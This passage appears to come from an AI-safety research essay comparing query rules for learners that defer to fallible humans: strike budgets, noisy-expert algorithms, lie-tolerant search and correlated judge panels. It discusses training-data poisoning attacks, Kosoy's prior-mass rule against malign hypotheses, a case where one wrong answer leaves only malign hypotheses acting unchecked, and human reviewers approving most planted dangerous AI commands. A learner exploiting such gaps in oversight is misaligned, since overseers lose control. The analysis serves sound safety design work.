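*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) applies the same principle to a learner whose labelled training examples an attacker may have altered. For each new case, the learner outputs a prediction and a number η. The prediction must be correct if the target is among the learner's hypotheses and the attacker altered at most a share η of the examples. The attacker may know the new case in advance and choose every alteration to make the learner get that case wrong.

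Earlier certificates guaranteed only that an attack could not change the prediction, so a learner that always says "no" would get one on every case. Where all the hypotheses with few errors on the examples agree, Balcan and colleagues can certify that the prediction is right. They also prove that no learner can be sure where these hypotheses disagree, because an attacker could have produced the same examples whichever of them was true.

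The method needs only a procedure for finding the hypothesis that best fits a set of examples, not a list of hypotheses. The learner adds many copies of the new case to the record, all labelled "no", and fits again. This gives the best-fitting hypothesis that labels the case "no", and the learner counts how many of the human's answers it contradicts. If it contradicts eight, "yes" is right as long as the human made at most seven mistakes. A consensus learner with a budget of seven mistakes could therefore act on "yes", while one with a budget of eight would have to ask or check whether a "yes" hypothesis does equally badly.

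This makes the strike rule usable for classes too large to list, but it depends on finding the best fit, and training a neural network usually finds only a good one. If training misses a better "no" hypothesis that contradicts only three answers, the learner overestimates how many wrong answers its "yes" can withstand and becomes too confident.

A learner that asks selectively can also receive a larger share of wrong answers. Suppose the attacker can alter 100 of 10,000 labels, or 1%. If the learner requests only 300 labels, all 100 false ones could be among them, and a third of the answers it receives would be wrong. Balcan and colleagues give active-learning algorithms whose guarantees hold against an attacker who adapts to the requests in this way. A designer who borrows the idea should therefore state the budget as a number of wrong answers to queries.

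### Independent errors and the size of a lead

If the human's errors are independent and each answer is wrong with probability at most e, where e is below one half, false hypotheses collect strikes faster than the true one. The learner can therefore compare strike counts instead of relying on a fixed budget, dropping a hypothesis when it has m more strikes than some other hypothesis. With equal priors, this is close to a Bayesian update that assumes an error rate of e, with the evidence counted in whole answers.

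The gap between the strike counts of the true hypothesis and any one rival changes only on cases where the two differ. On each of those, the human is right with probability at least 1 − e, in which case the rival gets the strike. This is the gambler's-ruin problem for a player with favourable odds, so the chance that the true hypothesis ever falls m strikes behind this rival is at most (e/(1 − e))^m, however long the run. With N − 1 rivals, the chance of losing the true hypothesis is at most N − 1 times this bound.

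At an error rate of 10%, e/(1 − e) is one ninth. With ten hypotheses, a lead of three gives a failure chance of up to 9/729, or 1.2%, just over an allowance of 1%. A lead of four lowers that limit to 0.14%.

While the true hypothesis is on the list, the learner asks only when at least one remaining rival disagrees with it. Each time, that rival falls behind the true hypothesis by at least 1 − 2e strikes on average. A rival drops out when it is m strikes behind, so it can account for at most m/(1 − 2e) queries on average, which is 4/0.8 = 5 in the example. Nine rivals therefore account for at most 45 queries on average. In the rare run that loses the true hypothesis, this bound covers only the queries up to the loss. After that, two false hypotheses could stay level and keep the learner asking for a long time.

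For the audited radiologist, the lead rule needs far fewer queries than the budget rule. Even at an error rate of 6.9%, the upper end of the audit's interval, a lead of three keeps the chance of failure below 0.4% and the average number of queries to at most about 31. The budget rule had to allow for 89 queries to be 99% safe at a 4% error rate. But the lead rule needs many more queries as the error rate approaches 50%. With ten hypotheses and a 1% allowed chance of failure, an error rate of 40% requires a lead of 17 and up to 765 queries on average, and a rate of 45% requires a lead of 34 and up to 3,060.

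All of this depends on the human's errors being independent. As with the Bayesian update, a longer lead does not protect the true hypothesis if the human is usually wrong about one kind of case. Under a budget, the errors can be related as long as there are at most k of them.

### Choosing between weather forecasters

The lead rule handles a special case of a problem that KWIK researchers had already solved, starting from what Li and colleagues called the noisy union algorithm. *The Adaptive k-Meteorologists Problem* (Diuk, Li and Leffler, 2009) describes a newcomer to a town with k weather forecasters. Each forecaster gives a probability of rain every morning, and one of them always gives the true probability. The newcomer has to state that probability to within ε or say "I don't know", and sees whether it rained only after saying "I don't know".

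Rain on a day with a 30% forecast doesn't prove the forecaster wrong, so the newcomer has to compare forecasters by squared error rather than look for one who is never wrong. A forecast of 0.3 scores 0.7² = 0.49 if it rains and 0.3² = 0.09 if it stays dry. On average, the true probability gets the lowest score, and a forecast that is off by d scores d² more.

1. If all the remaining forecasts lie within ε of one another, output the midpoint between the highest and the lowest.
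2. Otherwise say "I don't know" and observe the weather.
3. For every pair of forecasters who differed by at least ε/2, add the difference between their squared errors to a running total.
4. When a pair has had enough such comparisons, a number of order (1/ε²) ln(k/δ), drop whichever has the larger total error.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every forecast the learner states is accurate and it outputs "I don't know" O((k/ε²) ln(k/δ)) times. The adaptive version has k classes of forecasters, each needing its own KWIK learner, so the bound also includes the sum of these sub-learners' bounds, each at accuracy ε/8 and failure probability δ/(k + 1). Diuk and colleagues also prove a lower bound of Ω((k/ε²) ln(k/δ)). Their proof uses an environment that forces the learner to eliminate the wrong forecasters one by one, where each elimination is as hard as finding the worse of two slot machines.

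This scheme can handle a fallible human if each hypothesis assigns probabilities to her answers. If she errs at a known rate e, a hypothesis under which the right answer is yes gives "yes" a probability of 1 − e, and one under which it is no gives "yes" a probability of e. These probabilities differ by 1 − 2e, so ε has to be slightly smaller than that. The query bound becomes roughly N ln(N/δ)/(1 − 2e)², ignoring constants. As e approaches one half, it grows at the same rate as the number of queries the lead rule needs. Because the lower bound has the same form, no algorithm for the general problem can avoid query counts that grow in proportion to the number of hypotheses. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) obtains the same upper bound for a Bayesian learner whose hypotheses may use the whole history of observations.

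The theorem leaves the constant unspecified, so it does not give a usable number of comparisons. Diuk and colleagues settled by trial and error on 7 in a simulated stock-trading task, the smallest number that led to an optimal policy, and 50 in a simulated computer network. A designer cannot tune the number this way when a failed trial would do real harm.

### Asking a noisy expert with many hypotheses

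A bound proportional to N is too large to be useful for a list of a million hypotheses, unless they are related closely enough that one answer bears on many of them. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm, SAGE, that uses such structure. Each hypothesis is a function that gives a probability for each answer the expert could give. SAGE fits one function to the answers so far, then calculates how much any other function that fits them almost as well could differ from it on the current case. SAGE queries the expert if the difference could be large enough to change the preferred answer.

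With high probability, SAGE gives the answer the expert would most often give whenever it does not ask, so by that standard it makes no unassisted errors. It does make errors on cases it asks about, because it commits to a prediction before seeing the expert's answer, whereas a consensus learner would let the expert decide.

The number of queries depends on the margin, the gap between the probabilities of the expert's most likely answer and the next most likely. For a yes/no question with error rate e, the margin is 1 − 2e. If the margin never falls below ε₀ and there are N hypotheses, the query bound is of order E ln N/ε₀², up to logarithmic factors. E is the eluder dimension, roughly the length of the longest series of cases in which, for each case, some hypothesis nearly matches the truth on all the earlier cases but differs from it on this one. For an unstructured list of hypotheses,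 E can be as large as N − 1, so the bound can again grow roughly in proportion to the length of the list. For linear functions with d coefficients, E is only of order d, however many functions there are.

Sekhari and colleagues show that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. For a run of T cases, they construct a class of √T hypotheses. Any algorithm that makes fewer than √T queries on this class has an expected regret of at least √T on some instance, even though the expert's margin is large. With a million cases, the class has a thousand hypotheses, and an algorithm that makes fewer than a thousand queries can have an expected regret of at least a thousand mistakes.

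Each case on which the expert is almost equally likely to give either answer adds one query, because answers about other cases do not make it any clearer. When cases arrive at random and such cases are rare in the sense of Tsybakov noise, the bound on queries grows more slowly than T, so the learner asks less and less often, though it may never stop. If the share of cases with a margin below t is at most proportional to t, the bound grows as T to the power 2/3.

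The extension to imitation learning gives designers another reason to keep asking. If the expert is noisy, the number of demonstrations needed to learn from recordings alone can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Asking the expert in the states the learner actually reaches avoids this. The gap is much smaller when the expert is noiseless. In a test on cart-pole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the interactive algorithm matched learners that ask at every step while making far fewer queries.

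None of these results concerns the truth about the case. Like the Bayesian imitator, SAGE learns any mistake that the expert usually makes.

### Trading questions for mistakes

A learner can need far fewer answers to settle on a hypothesis if it is allowed to make wrong predictions along the way. In *Information-theoretic Limits of Online Classification with Noisy Labels*, Wu, Grama and Szpankowski study a learner that predicts every case, then sees a noisy answer, and is judged against the true label. They cite an earlier result that, with N hypotheses and answers that are each wrong with probability at most η < 1/2, the expected number of wrong predictions is at most log N/(1 − 2√(η(1 − η))), however long the run. When η is 10%, this bound is 2.5 times the bound for perfect answers. Going from a thousand hypotheses to a million only doubles the bound.

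The learner gets this by receiving an answer after every case, so it saves the human no work. It suits a designer who can get answers easily and can tolerate some mistakes during training, before the learner acts on anything important.

Wu and colleagues also show that the bound depends on how well the answers distinguish true yeses from true noes, which is different from how often they are wrong. For example, one person might err up to 45% of the time in both directions, while another never reports a tumour that isn't there but misses up to 90% of real ones. By their measure, the Hellinger gap, the second person's answers separate the two cases about ten times better. If that person reports a tumour, there is one. But the learner must know that the errors run in one direction, because an equal-strikes rule would treat each miss as evidence against the true hypothesis.

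The same applies to the people who approved 86% of Anthropic's planted dangerous commands. If they never refused a safe command, one refusal would prove that a command was dangerous. Lowering the odds of danger a hundredfold would take more than 30 independent approvals. A designer whose audit measures false alarms and misses separately should therefore let the two kinds of error count differently against the hypotheses.

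A learner can also compromise between asking whenever its hypotheses disagree and guessing every time. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) describes an enumeration algorithm that may make up to j mistakes. It follows the majority of the remaining hypotheses when the minority is small enough, and otherwise abstains. With N hypotheses, allowing j mistakes lowers the limit on abstentions from N − 1 to (j + 1)N^(1/(j+1)). For a million hypotheses, allowing one mistake lowers the limit from 999,999 to 2,000, and allowing two lowers it to 300.

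A consensus learner cannot adopt this rule unchanged. The algorithm receives the true label after every case, including the ones it predicts, so it can detect when the majority was wrong. A learner that gets labels only when it asks the human could repeat the same mistake indefinitely. The algorithm also deletes a hypothesis at its first contradiction, so if labels can be wrong, it must allow each hypothesis more than one strike.

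### When no hypothesis is exactly right

So far, only the human's mistakes have caused strikes against the true hypothesis. If the list contains only approximations, the best one will also get strikes when the human is right. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) extends KWIK learning to this situation. A standard KWIK learner cannot be guaranteed to stay within ε of the truth if none of its hypotheses is that close, so the agnostic version allows for an approximation error.

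If the best hypothesis is always within D of the truth, but not always exact, the tolerance has to grow by about 2D. Suppose the outputs are numbers and the human reports them exactly. The learner acts when all the remaining outputs fit in an interval of width 2(D + ε), and it predicts the midpoint. The best hypothesis is within D + ε of the midpoint and within D of the truth, so the prediction is off by at most 2D + ε. If the outputs are more spread out, the learner asks. Whatever number the human reports, at least one hypothesis is more than D + ε away from it, and the learner can delete that one. The best hypothesis is never deleted, because it is always within D of the reported number, so N − 1 queries are enough, as before.

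A tolerance below 2D may be impossible to meet. Suppose D is 0.1, one hypothesis always predicts 0.4, and the other always predicts 0.6. If every answer so far has been 0.5, either hypothesis could be the good approximation, so the next true value could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. Even the best prediction, 0.5, could be off by 0.2, and more answers of 0.5 would not change that. A learner with a tolerance below 0.2 would therefore keep asking about every new case.

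Szita and Szepesvári show that learning can be "substantially slower" in this framework even on simple problems, although it still supports efficient reinforcement learning. Fitting a line illustrates why. With exact answers from a true line, two points determine all the others, and Balsubramani notes that n answers are enough for a linear function with n coefficients. But if each answer can deviate from the best line by up to D, and the two points are a hundredth of a unit apart, deviations in opposite directions can put the extrapolated line off by about 200D one unit away. The learner has to ask again there, and an opponent who chooses the cases can make that happen many times. Random noise slows learning for a similar reason, and for linear functions it raises Balsubramani's bound from n to about n³/ε⁴.

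The strike rule is easier to adapt when answers are yes/no. Suppose that over the whole run the best hypothesis is wrong on at most b cases and the human is wrong at most k times. Each strike against the best hypothesis comes from one of these mistakes, so it gets at most b + k strikes and survives if the learner drops hypotheses at b + k + 1. The learner acts without asking only when the best hypothesis agrees, so it makes at most b unassisted errors. With N hypotheses, it makes at most N(b + k + 1) − 1 queries. For ten hypotheses, b = 3 and k = 2, the limits are 59 queries and three unassisted errors. Even three such errors may be too many. The rule partly answers Demski's worry that a near-copy of the true hypothesis would be dropped, but only if the designer can bound the near-copy's mistakes in advance.

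If the best hypothesis errs at a steady rate, there is no fixed b, and questions become much less efficient. For cases drawn at random, *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (Price and Zhou, 2023) cites a known lower limit of order dη²/ε² queries, where d measures the complexity of the class, η is the error rate of its best member, and ε is how far the learner's error rate may exceed η. If the best member errs on 10% of cases and the learner may err on 11%, the limit is of order 100 queries per unit of complexity.

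Even a perfect expert may not help a learner whose policy class doesn't include the expert's policy. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) constructs a problem in which the expert acts optimally, some policy in the class earns the same reward, and the learner may ask the expert what to do in any state. In the worst case, the learner still needs about as many queries as it would without an expert, because the expert earns that reward through choices that no policy in the class would make.

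### Kosoy's prior-mass rule

The rule that Kosoy sketched under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* reduces the number of questions by letting the learner act without asking when one answer has a large enough lead in prior weight. It requires known bounds on two prior weights. The true hypothesis weighs at least w (Kosoy's δ), and malign hypotheses together weigh at most B (Kosoy's ε). The learner discards every hypothesis that weighs less than w. For each yes/no case, it adds up the prior weights of the remaining hypotheses that answer yes and of those that answer no. If one side leads by more than B, or the other side is empty, the learner gives the leading answer. Otherwise it asks, and deletes every hypothesis that the answer contradicts.

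If an answer leads by more than B, the harmless hypotheses would have favoured it on their own. Kosoy assumes that any answer favoured by a set of harmless hypotheses is safe, and wanted a formal justification. While the remaining weight is well above B, each query about halves it, because the learner asks only when the sides are nearly level. Once the weight nears B, at most about B/w hypotheses are left and each query removes at least one, so the total is about log(1/B) + B/w queries. With B at 1% and w at 0.01%, that is roughly 107, whereas a learner that waited for full agreement could need 9,999.

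The count assumes that every answer is correct. Suppose four hypotheses remain, each with weight 0.1, and B is 0.2. Two are harmless, including the true one, and predict no. The other two are malign and predict yes. The two sides have equal weight, so the learner asks, and the human mistakenly says yes. The learner discards both harmless hypotheses. It now acts without asking whenever the two malign hypotheses agree, because the other side is empty.

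A single answer cannot leave only malign hypotheses while the remaining weight is above 3B, because each side of a near tie then includes some harmless ones. But an early wrong answer can still delete the true hypothesis, and later correct answers may then remove the remaining harmless hypotheses, which are false, until only malign ones are left.

A strike allowance fixes this part of the rule. If the human makes at most k mistakes and the learner removes a hypothesis only at its (k+1)th strike, the true hypothesis survives, so malign hypotheses can never be the only ones left. Each near tie still gives a strike to almost half of the remaining weight, and each later query gives one to at least one hypothesis. Both terms of the query count therefore grow by a factor of about k + 1, apart from constants and an extra log(k + 1) in the first term. Allowing two mistakes raises the count from 107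 queries to a few hundred.

Kosoy also assumes that asking instead of acting can never make safe behaviour unsafe, and the allowance does not fix this. Kosoy said that this assumption "can and should be questioned". The Waymo car in Austin had stopped at the school bus when it asked for help, and it drove on because of the answer.

It also doesn't make the ratio B/w small. Christiano thought there was a significant probability that the ratio is 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would make even the error-free rule useless. Cohen expected malign hypotheses to be no simpler than the true one, because a malign hypothesis has to compute the truth and also decide when to depart from it. Christiano replied that a program can be simpler than a subroutine it contains, for example if it generates the subroutine from a compressed description. A designer can estimate k with an audit but has no way to measure the ratio.

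### The rules side by side

In the table, N is the number of hypotheses. Every row except the agnostic ones assumes that the true hypothesis is among these N. "Order" means the bound omits constants and, for SAGE, further logarithmic factors.

| Rule | Assumption about the answers | Query bound | Unassisted errors | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | All correct | N − 1 | None | One wrong answer |
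| Strike budget | At most k wrong | N(k + 1) − 1 | None | Wrong answer number k + 1 |
| Strike budget, best hypothesis wrong on at most b cases | At most k wrong | N(b + k + 1) − 1 | At most b | More than b + k strikes against the best hypothesis |
| Robustly-reliable prediction | At most a share η of labels corrupted | Depends on the class and the cases | None among predictions certified at level η | More corruption, or a poor search for dissenting hypotheses |
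| Lead of m strikes | Independent errors, each with probability at most e < ½ | (N − 1)m/(1 − 2e) on average, while the true hypothesis survives | None, except with probability at most (N − 1)(e/(1 − e))^m | Related errors, or a kind of case people usually get wrong |
| k-meteorologists | Random, with probabilities that one hypothesis gives correctly | Order (N/ε²) ln(N/δ) | None larger than ε, except with probability δ | Answer probabilities that no hypothesis describes |
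| SAGE, margin at least ε₀ | Random, with probabilities that one hypothesis gives correctly | Order E ln N/ε₀², with E at most N − 1 | None against the expert's usual answer, with high probability | An expert who is usually wrong; many close calls |
| Prediction with a noisy answer after every case | Independent errors, each with probability at most η < ½ | Every case | Order log N in total | Error rates of one half or more in both directions |
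| Agnostic KWIK, exact numerical answers | Correct, and within D of the best hypothesis | N − 1 | Off by at most 2D + ε | Approximation errors above D, or noisy answers |
| Prior-mass rule | All correct | About log(1/B) + B/w | None that are unsafe, if Kosoy's assumptions hold | One wrong answer |
| Prior-mass rule with strikes | At most k wrong | About k + 1 times as many | As above | Wrong answer number k + 1, or a human whose answers make safe behaviour unsafe |

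## Repeating questions and asking several people

A strike rule protects the true hypothesis from a wrong answer, but the learner still acts on that answer in the current case. Asking the same question several times, or asking several people, makes the answer itself more reliable. A majority of three answers is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong. If each answer is wrong with probability 10%, independently of the others, this happens with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. With five answers, the probability is about 0.9%.

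Two matching answers settle a majority of three, so the learner needs a third only when the first two differ. At a 10% error rate, that happens 18% of the time, so the learner needs an average of 2.18 answers per question.

Repeating questions is an inefficient way to protect the true hypothesis. Suppose the enumeration algorithm makes all nine queries in the running example and 10% of answers are wrong. The learner keeps the true hypothesis with probability 39% if it relies on single answers, 77% with majorities of three and 93% with majorities of five. Majorities of five can take 45 answers. Requiring a lead of four strikes also takes at most 45 answers on average, but it loses the true hypothesis with probability at most 0.14%, because it combines evidence from different cases. The main reason to repeat a question is therefore to get that case right.

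### Errors that survive repetition

Suppose a radiologist always gives the wrong answer on 4% of the queried scans and slips 6.25% of the time on the rest. Her overall error rate is again 10%. A majority of three of her answers is wrong 5.1% of the time and a majority of five 4.2%, but more repeats can't bring the rate below 4%.

When people are usually wrong, a majority vote is wrong even more often than one person. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the planted dangerous commands. If three such people judged each command independently, the majority would approve 95% of the dangerous ones. Blocking a command if anyone refuses it would let through only 64%, but it would also cause more false alarms. If each person refused 5% of safe commands, this rule would block 14% of them.

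Asking someone else can catch errors that come from one person's habits, but not misconceptions that both people share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the exact relation for two judges who are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, both are wrong with probability p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)). With error rates of 10% and 5%, this is 0.5% if the errors are independent, and 5% if the better judge is wrong only when the other is too. At a correlation of 0.3 it is about 2.5%, so the other judge's disagreement exposes only about half of the better judge's errors, compared with 90% if the errors are independent.

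Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues ask each judge about a statement and its opposite, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. A judge who accepts both must be wrong about one, so two judges who both accept both make the same error. The fraction of statement pairs where this happens is a lower limit on their shared error. The check misses judges who consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

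### How strongly judges' errors are correlated

A standard formula treats n judges with an average error correlation of ρ as equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. This number never exceeds 1/ρ, however many judges the designer adds.

Kohli (2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) had nine AI models from seven families judge how the sentences in each pair relate logically, using pairs from three data sets. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026, *Agreement Overstates Evidence*) tested models that choose the better of two responses. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of three AI forecasters.

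| Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| 9 AI models (Kohli) | 0.33–0.39 | 2.2–2.5 |
| 10 people on the same tasks (Kohli) | 0.08–0.16 | 4.0–5.8 |
| 10 judges built from 5 open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 6 leading and 5 open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |
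| 3 AI forecasters (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.77 | 1.2 |

People seem to share fewer errors than AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Kohli's figures for people are probably too favourable, because the answer key was the majority view of 100 annotators, so a mistake that most people make would count as correct.

On one of Kohli's data sets, all nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of the items they agreed on. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the nine models' combined accuracy and that of independent judges. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions had a correct answer from at least one of 15 models, but the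 majority was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Choosing models from different companies does not make their errors independent. In one of Hossain and colleagues' tests, GPT, Claude and Grok were each 91–93% accurate, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding weaker models made the panel's errors more independent but lowered the accuracy of its majority vote from 93.3% to 91.5%. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between them but hardly changed how often both accepted the same false claim.

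Combining people with AI is more promising when they fail on different cases. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), individual physicians named the right diagnosis in 30–38% of the cases that a language model had missed. That is a useful second opinion, although a single physician would still miss the diagnosis in most of those cases.

Correlated answers are especially dangerous if the learner counts them separately when it updates its weights. Suppose five people give the same wrong answer and the learner assumes independent errors at a rate of 5%. It multiplies the odds against the true hypothesis by 19 for each answer, or by about 2.5 million in total, after a single case. The learner should treat the panel's verdict as one answer, with the error rate that an audit finds for such verdicts. If a yes/no verdict is wrong 9.1% of the time, the odds should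 shift by a factor of only 10. *JABER* (2026) describes a method that jointly updates beliefs about whether a label is right and whether the judges share a bias, so that agreement can count as evidence for either.

### Searching with lies

In the Rényi-Ulam game, as Ulam posed it, a questioner has to find a number between one and a million by asking yes/no questions. If every answer is truthful, 20 questions are enough. *Searching games with errors* (Pelc, 2002) reports that the questioner needs 25 if one answer may be a lie, 29 if two may be, and 33 if three may be.

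These figures match a simple counting limit. For the questioner to be sure of the number, every combination of a number and a pattern of lies must produce a different sequence of answers, and n yes/no answers allow only 2ⁿ sequences. With at most one lie there are n + 1 patterns, since any one of the n answers could be a lie, or none could. A million numbers therefore require 1,000,000 × (n + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ, which first holds at n = 25.

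To get close to this limit, the questioner keeps a strike count for each number, as a learner with an error budget does for each hypothesis. Each number's weight is how many ways the lies still allowed if that number is correct could fall among the remaining questions. The best question splits the total weight as evenly as possible.

In *Coping with errors in binary search procedures*, Rivest, Meyer and colleagues (1980) solved the version in which every question asks whether the number is below some value. With n numbers and at most E lies, their method takes log₂ n + E log₂ log₂ n questions, plus a term of order E log E. They also showed that allowing other yes/no questions would not significantly improve on this. For a million numbers, log₂ log₂ n is about 4.3, so each of the first few lies adds roughly four questions.

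By the same theory, a questioner with ten hypotheses needs seven questions if one answer may be wrong and nine or ten if two may be. The strike budget in the previous section allowed for 19 and 29 questions, respectively. The questioner in the game needs fewer because it can choose any question. To split ten hypotheses evenly, a learner needs a case for which five predict yes and five predict no. A consensus learner has to deal with the next patient or the next stretch of road, where perhaps only one false hypothesis disagrees with the rest, and a correct answer then gives a strike only to that hypothesis.

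The questioner in the game also does no harm while searching. A consensus learner has to handle each case as it arrives, so it can't put off a disputed case to ask about more informative ones first.

A budget can also tolerate a higher error rate when the learner chooses its own questions. To find one number among a million despite nine or more lies, the questioner needs three questions per lie plus 26, so lies must make up less than a third of the answers. Pelc reports that if as many as a third of all answers may be wrong, no strategy is sure to find one object among five or more. When the environment chooses the cases, a strike budget for N hypotheses already fails at an error rate of 1/N, which is 10% for ten hypotheses.

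If a learner invents its own cases, people may find them hard to judge. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, describe how Lang and Baum tried to teach a system to recognize handwritten digits this way. The algorithm produced blurs midway between a 5 and a 7, and people's answers about them were very inconsistent.

More powerful questions also help less when no hypothesis is exactly right. In *Robust Interactive Learning*, Balcan and Hanneke (2011) let a learner show a person a set of pictures and ask for one that shows a house, for example. The lower limit on the number of queries is still of order dη²/ε², the same as for ordinary questions in the previous section.

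### Correcting persistent errors with related questions

If the human would repeat a mistake when asked again, the learner has to ask about related cases instead. Angluin and colleagues study rules under which the answer is yes when at least one of several combinations of features is present. Under such a rule, if the answer is yes for a patient with fever and a rash, it must also be yes for a patient with fever, a rash and a cough. A human who says yes to the first and no to the second has made a mistake, but the conflict doesn't show which answer is wrong.

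Their algorithm learns such rules even if an adversary chooses which questions get persistently wrong answers, and its running time grows only polynomially with the total size of the affected cases. However, it also needs a second kind of question, in which the learner proposes a complete rule and gets an always truthful reply that either confirms the rule or gives a case on which it fails. For a consensus learner, the nearest equivalent to this reply is a fact such as a biopsy result, which may arrive only after the learner has acted.

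Persistent errors are easier to correct when they are independent across questions. In *Learning Fallible Deterministic Finite Automata*, Ron and Rubinfeld show that a learner can then use the structure of the rule to correct most of them, at any error rate below one half. If the doctor uses an outdated definition of a disease, her errors are not independent. She misjudges all the related cases in the same way, so asking her more questions would only confirm the mistake.

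Another option is to ask a new person each time. *Optimal Algorithms for Learning Partitions with Faulty Oracles* (DePavia, Medrano Martín del Campo and Tani, 2024) studies a learner that sorts items into groups by asking whether two items belong together. The learner can recover the groups exactly despite a limited number of wrong answers if asking again can produce a different answer. If repeating a question always gets the same answer, even a small number of errors makes exact recovery impossible. Their example is a crowdsourcing project in which a competitor has planted some workers. Using a new worker for every question limits how many false answers the planted workers can give, but it does not help with a mistake that most workers make.

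### Letting the human say "I don't know"

A person who is forced to answer may guess, and a wrong guess counts against the true hypothesis. In the audit example, 10 of the radiologist's 12 errors fell on 50 faint scans. If she had declined to judge those scans, her error rate would have fallen from 4% to 0.8%, or two errors on the other 250. But hypotheses that differ only on faint scans would then all stay plausible, so the learner would keep asking about those scans.

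A learner can cope with many missing answers without asking many more questions. In *Randomly Fallible Teachers*, Angluin and Slonim studied rules of the fever-and-rash kind with a teacher who does not know the answer to half the questions, even when the learner repeats them. If the learner can also propose complete rules and get truthful replies, it still identifies a rule with m combinations of n features exactly, with high probability, in an expected number of queries of order mn².

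Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016), in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, show that abstentions can themselves carry information. Their learner looks for a cut-off on a scale from 0 to 1, and each time it asks about a point, the labeller answers yes, answers no or abstains. The results depend on three conditions:

1. The labeller is at least as likely to abstain on a case near the cut-off as on one farther away, and any answer given is wrong at most half the time. This is enough to make the final estimate reliable if the algorithm stops.
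2. At distance x from the cut-off, the labeller answers with probability at least f(x), and an answer is wrong with probability at most ½(1 − Cx^β). Here f never falls as x grows, and C and β are constants. This limits how many queries the algorithm needs.
3. The labeller answers with probability exactly f(x), and f keeps falling by at least a fixed proportion whenever the distance shrinks by a third. The abstention rate then shows where the cut-off is.

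The algorithm keeps an interval that should contain the cut-off and repeatedly asks about the points a quarter, half and three quarters of the way along it. If the labeller says no significantly more often than yes at the first point, the cut-off lies to its right. If the labeller abstains significantly more often at the middle point than at the first, the cut-off is closer to the middle point than to the first. In either case the algorithm discards the first quarter of the interval. It applies the same tests in reverse to the last quarter, and starts again with the shorter interval.

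It acts on whichever test gives a clear result first, so it adapts to the labeller without knowing f, C or β. To locate the cut-off to within ε, it needs about ε^(−2β)/f(ε/2) queries under the first two conditions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Under the first and third, it needs about 1/f(ε/2). If the labeller answers with probability √x, β is 1 and ε is 0.01, the first formula gives about 140,000 queries and the second about 14.

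If the abstention rate is flat around the cut-off, abstentions don't help locate it, and the algorithm must rely on the noisy answers. The method also assumes that the learner chooses the points and that the labeller responds independently each time. Neither assumption usually holds for a consensus learner with real cases, so we shouldn't expect it to achieve savings on this scale.

The learner can still handle abstentions safely. When the human abstains, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the human would abstain if that hypothesis were true. If that probability is the same for every hypothesis, the relative weights don't change and no hypothesis gets a strike. If the radiologist abstains more often when there is a tumour, the learner should count an abstention as some evidence of a tumour.

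### Pairing a cheap labeller with a reliable one

Zhang and Chaudhuri (2015), in *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers*, consider a hospital where a resident labels scans cheaply but sometimes wrongly, while a physician is reliable but expensive. The physician's labels define the target. Like a consensus learner, their algorithm asks only when the classifiers still under consideration disagree, but it must also decide whom to ask.

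The learner can train a second classifier to predict where the resident and the physician differ, then ask the physician when it predicts a difference and the resident otherwise. Zhang and Chaudhuri show that this method can be inconsistent, meaning that the learner may not converge on the best classifier however much data it gets. If the second classifier can't represent the differences exactly, it will miss some of them. On those scans the learner records the resident's mistakes as correct labels, and more data does not average these mistakes out because they are systematic. A miss is therefore much worse than a false alarm, which only leads to an unnecessary question to the physician.

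Their algorithm therefore sets a strict limit on missed differences and, within that limit, sends as few cases as possible to the physician. It works in rounds, each requiring a more accurate result than the last. At the start of each round, the physician and the resident both label a random sample of the scans still in dispute, and the algorithm trains a new difference classifier on that sample.

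Training the difference classifier only on disputed scans takes fewer labels because its error rate can be higher. Suppose 10% of scans are in dispute and the final classifier may be wrong on an extra 1% of all scans. The difference classifier can then miss differences on roughly 10% of the disputed scans. If it were trained on all scans, it could miss them on only 1%.

The method saves physician time if the resident is right about a good share of the disputed scans and the difference classifier can identify which ones. If the resident makes mistakes near the boundary, where the later disputes fall, nearly all the later questions go to the physician. In the worst case, the physician answers on the order of as many questions as without the resident. The guarantee is relative to the physician's labels, so it does not cover mistakes that the physician and the resident share.

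### When to repeat, escalate or accept an abstention

The choice depends on how many errors people repeat and how many they share with others. The audit's retest shows which errors people repeat if it includes every question they got wrong. Asking other people the same questions shows which errors are shared. Suppose the 12 errors in 300 answers include five that the same person repeats and four that most other people make too. Repeating questions can then reduce the error rate from 4% to about 1.7%, and asking a panel can reduce it to about 1.3%. These estimates are rough because they rest on so few errors, so the designer should plan for higher figures.

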